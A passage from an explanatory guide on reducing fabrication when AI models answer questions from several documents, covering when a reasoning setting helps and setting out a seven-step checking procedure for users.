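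The evidence for reasoning is stronger when the model is calculating, comparing or checking. On TrapQA's questions about similar scientists, a higher reasoning setting cut Claude's errors by about three quarters. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026) found that Qwen3 models were better at locating and correcting fabricated passages with reasoning switched on. They also gave definite verdicts more often, which is useful in a checker only if the verdicts are right.

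Reasoning is a poor safeguard when the documents lack the answer, because most of the open models that Zhang and colleagues tested with and without it were more likely to answer anyway when it was on. A user can reasonably turn it on for a calculation or a check, but should still ask separately whether the documents contain the answer.

### A procedure for several documents

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for working with several documents. The results for individual remedies support these steps:

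1. **Confirm that the files arrived.** Ask for the last sentence of each document and search for it in the original. Models have described images they never received, and a file that breaks off early gives no obvious sign that text is missing.
2. **Ask whether the documents contain the answer.** Do this before asking what the answer is, and say that "not in the documents" is an acceptable reply. Neutral questions produced fewer fabrications in Jung and Gonen's test. Treat a yes as provisional, because the models in MisleadQA often failed to reject near misses.
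3. **Collect the evidence.** For a specific question, ask for exact quotations from each document, with its name, and search for them. Leave out documents on similar subjects that aren't needed, since these lowered some models' scores. For a general summary, have the model work from the full text, because extraction lost important content in Yuan and Zhang's study.
4. **Calculate separately.** Put the figures in a table, check them against the documents, and only then ask for the comparison, with reasoning switched on. One swapped figure can invalidate every conclusion that follows from it.
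5. **Ask for a short answer that separates findings from inferences.** Tell the model to use only the documents and to cite a passage for each claim. Extra length adds claims that can go wrong, and a label on each inference shows the reader where the documents stop.
6. **Check the draft with another model.** Give it the documents and one sentence at a time, keeping together any documents that a claim combines. This should catch many unsupported claims, but the best verifiers still miss some and flag sound ones.
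7. **Read the cited passages for every claim that affects a decision.** Include claims that the checker passed, and start with explanations and recommendations, since fabrications in the clinical summaries were most common in the plan. Compare the wording with the source and not with memory, which the summary may already have changed.
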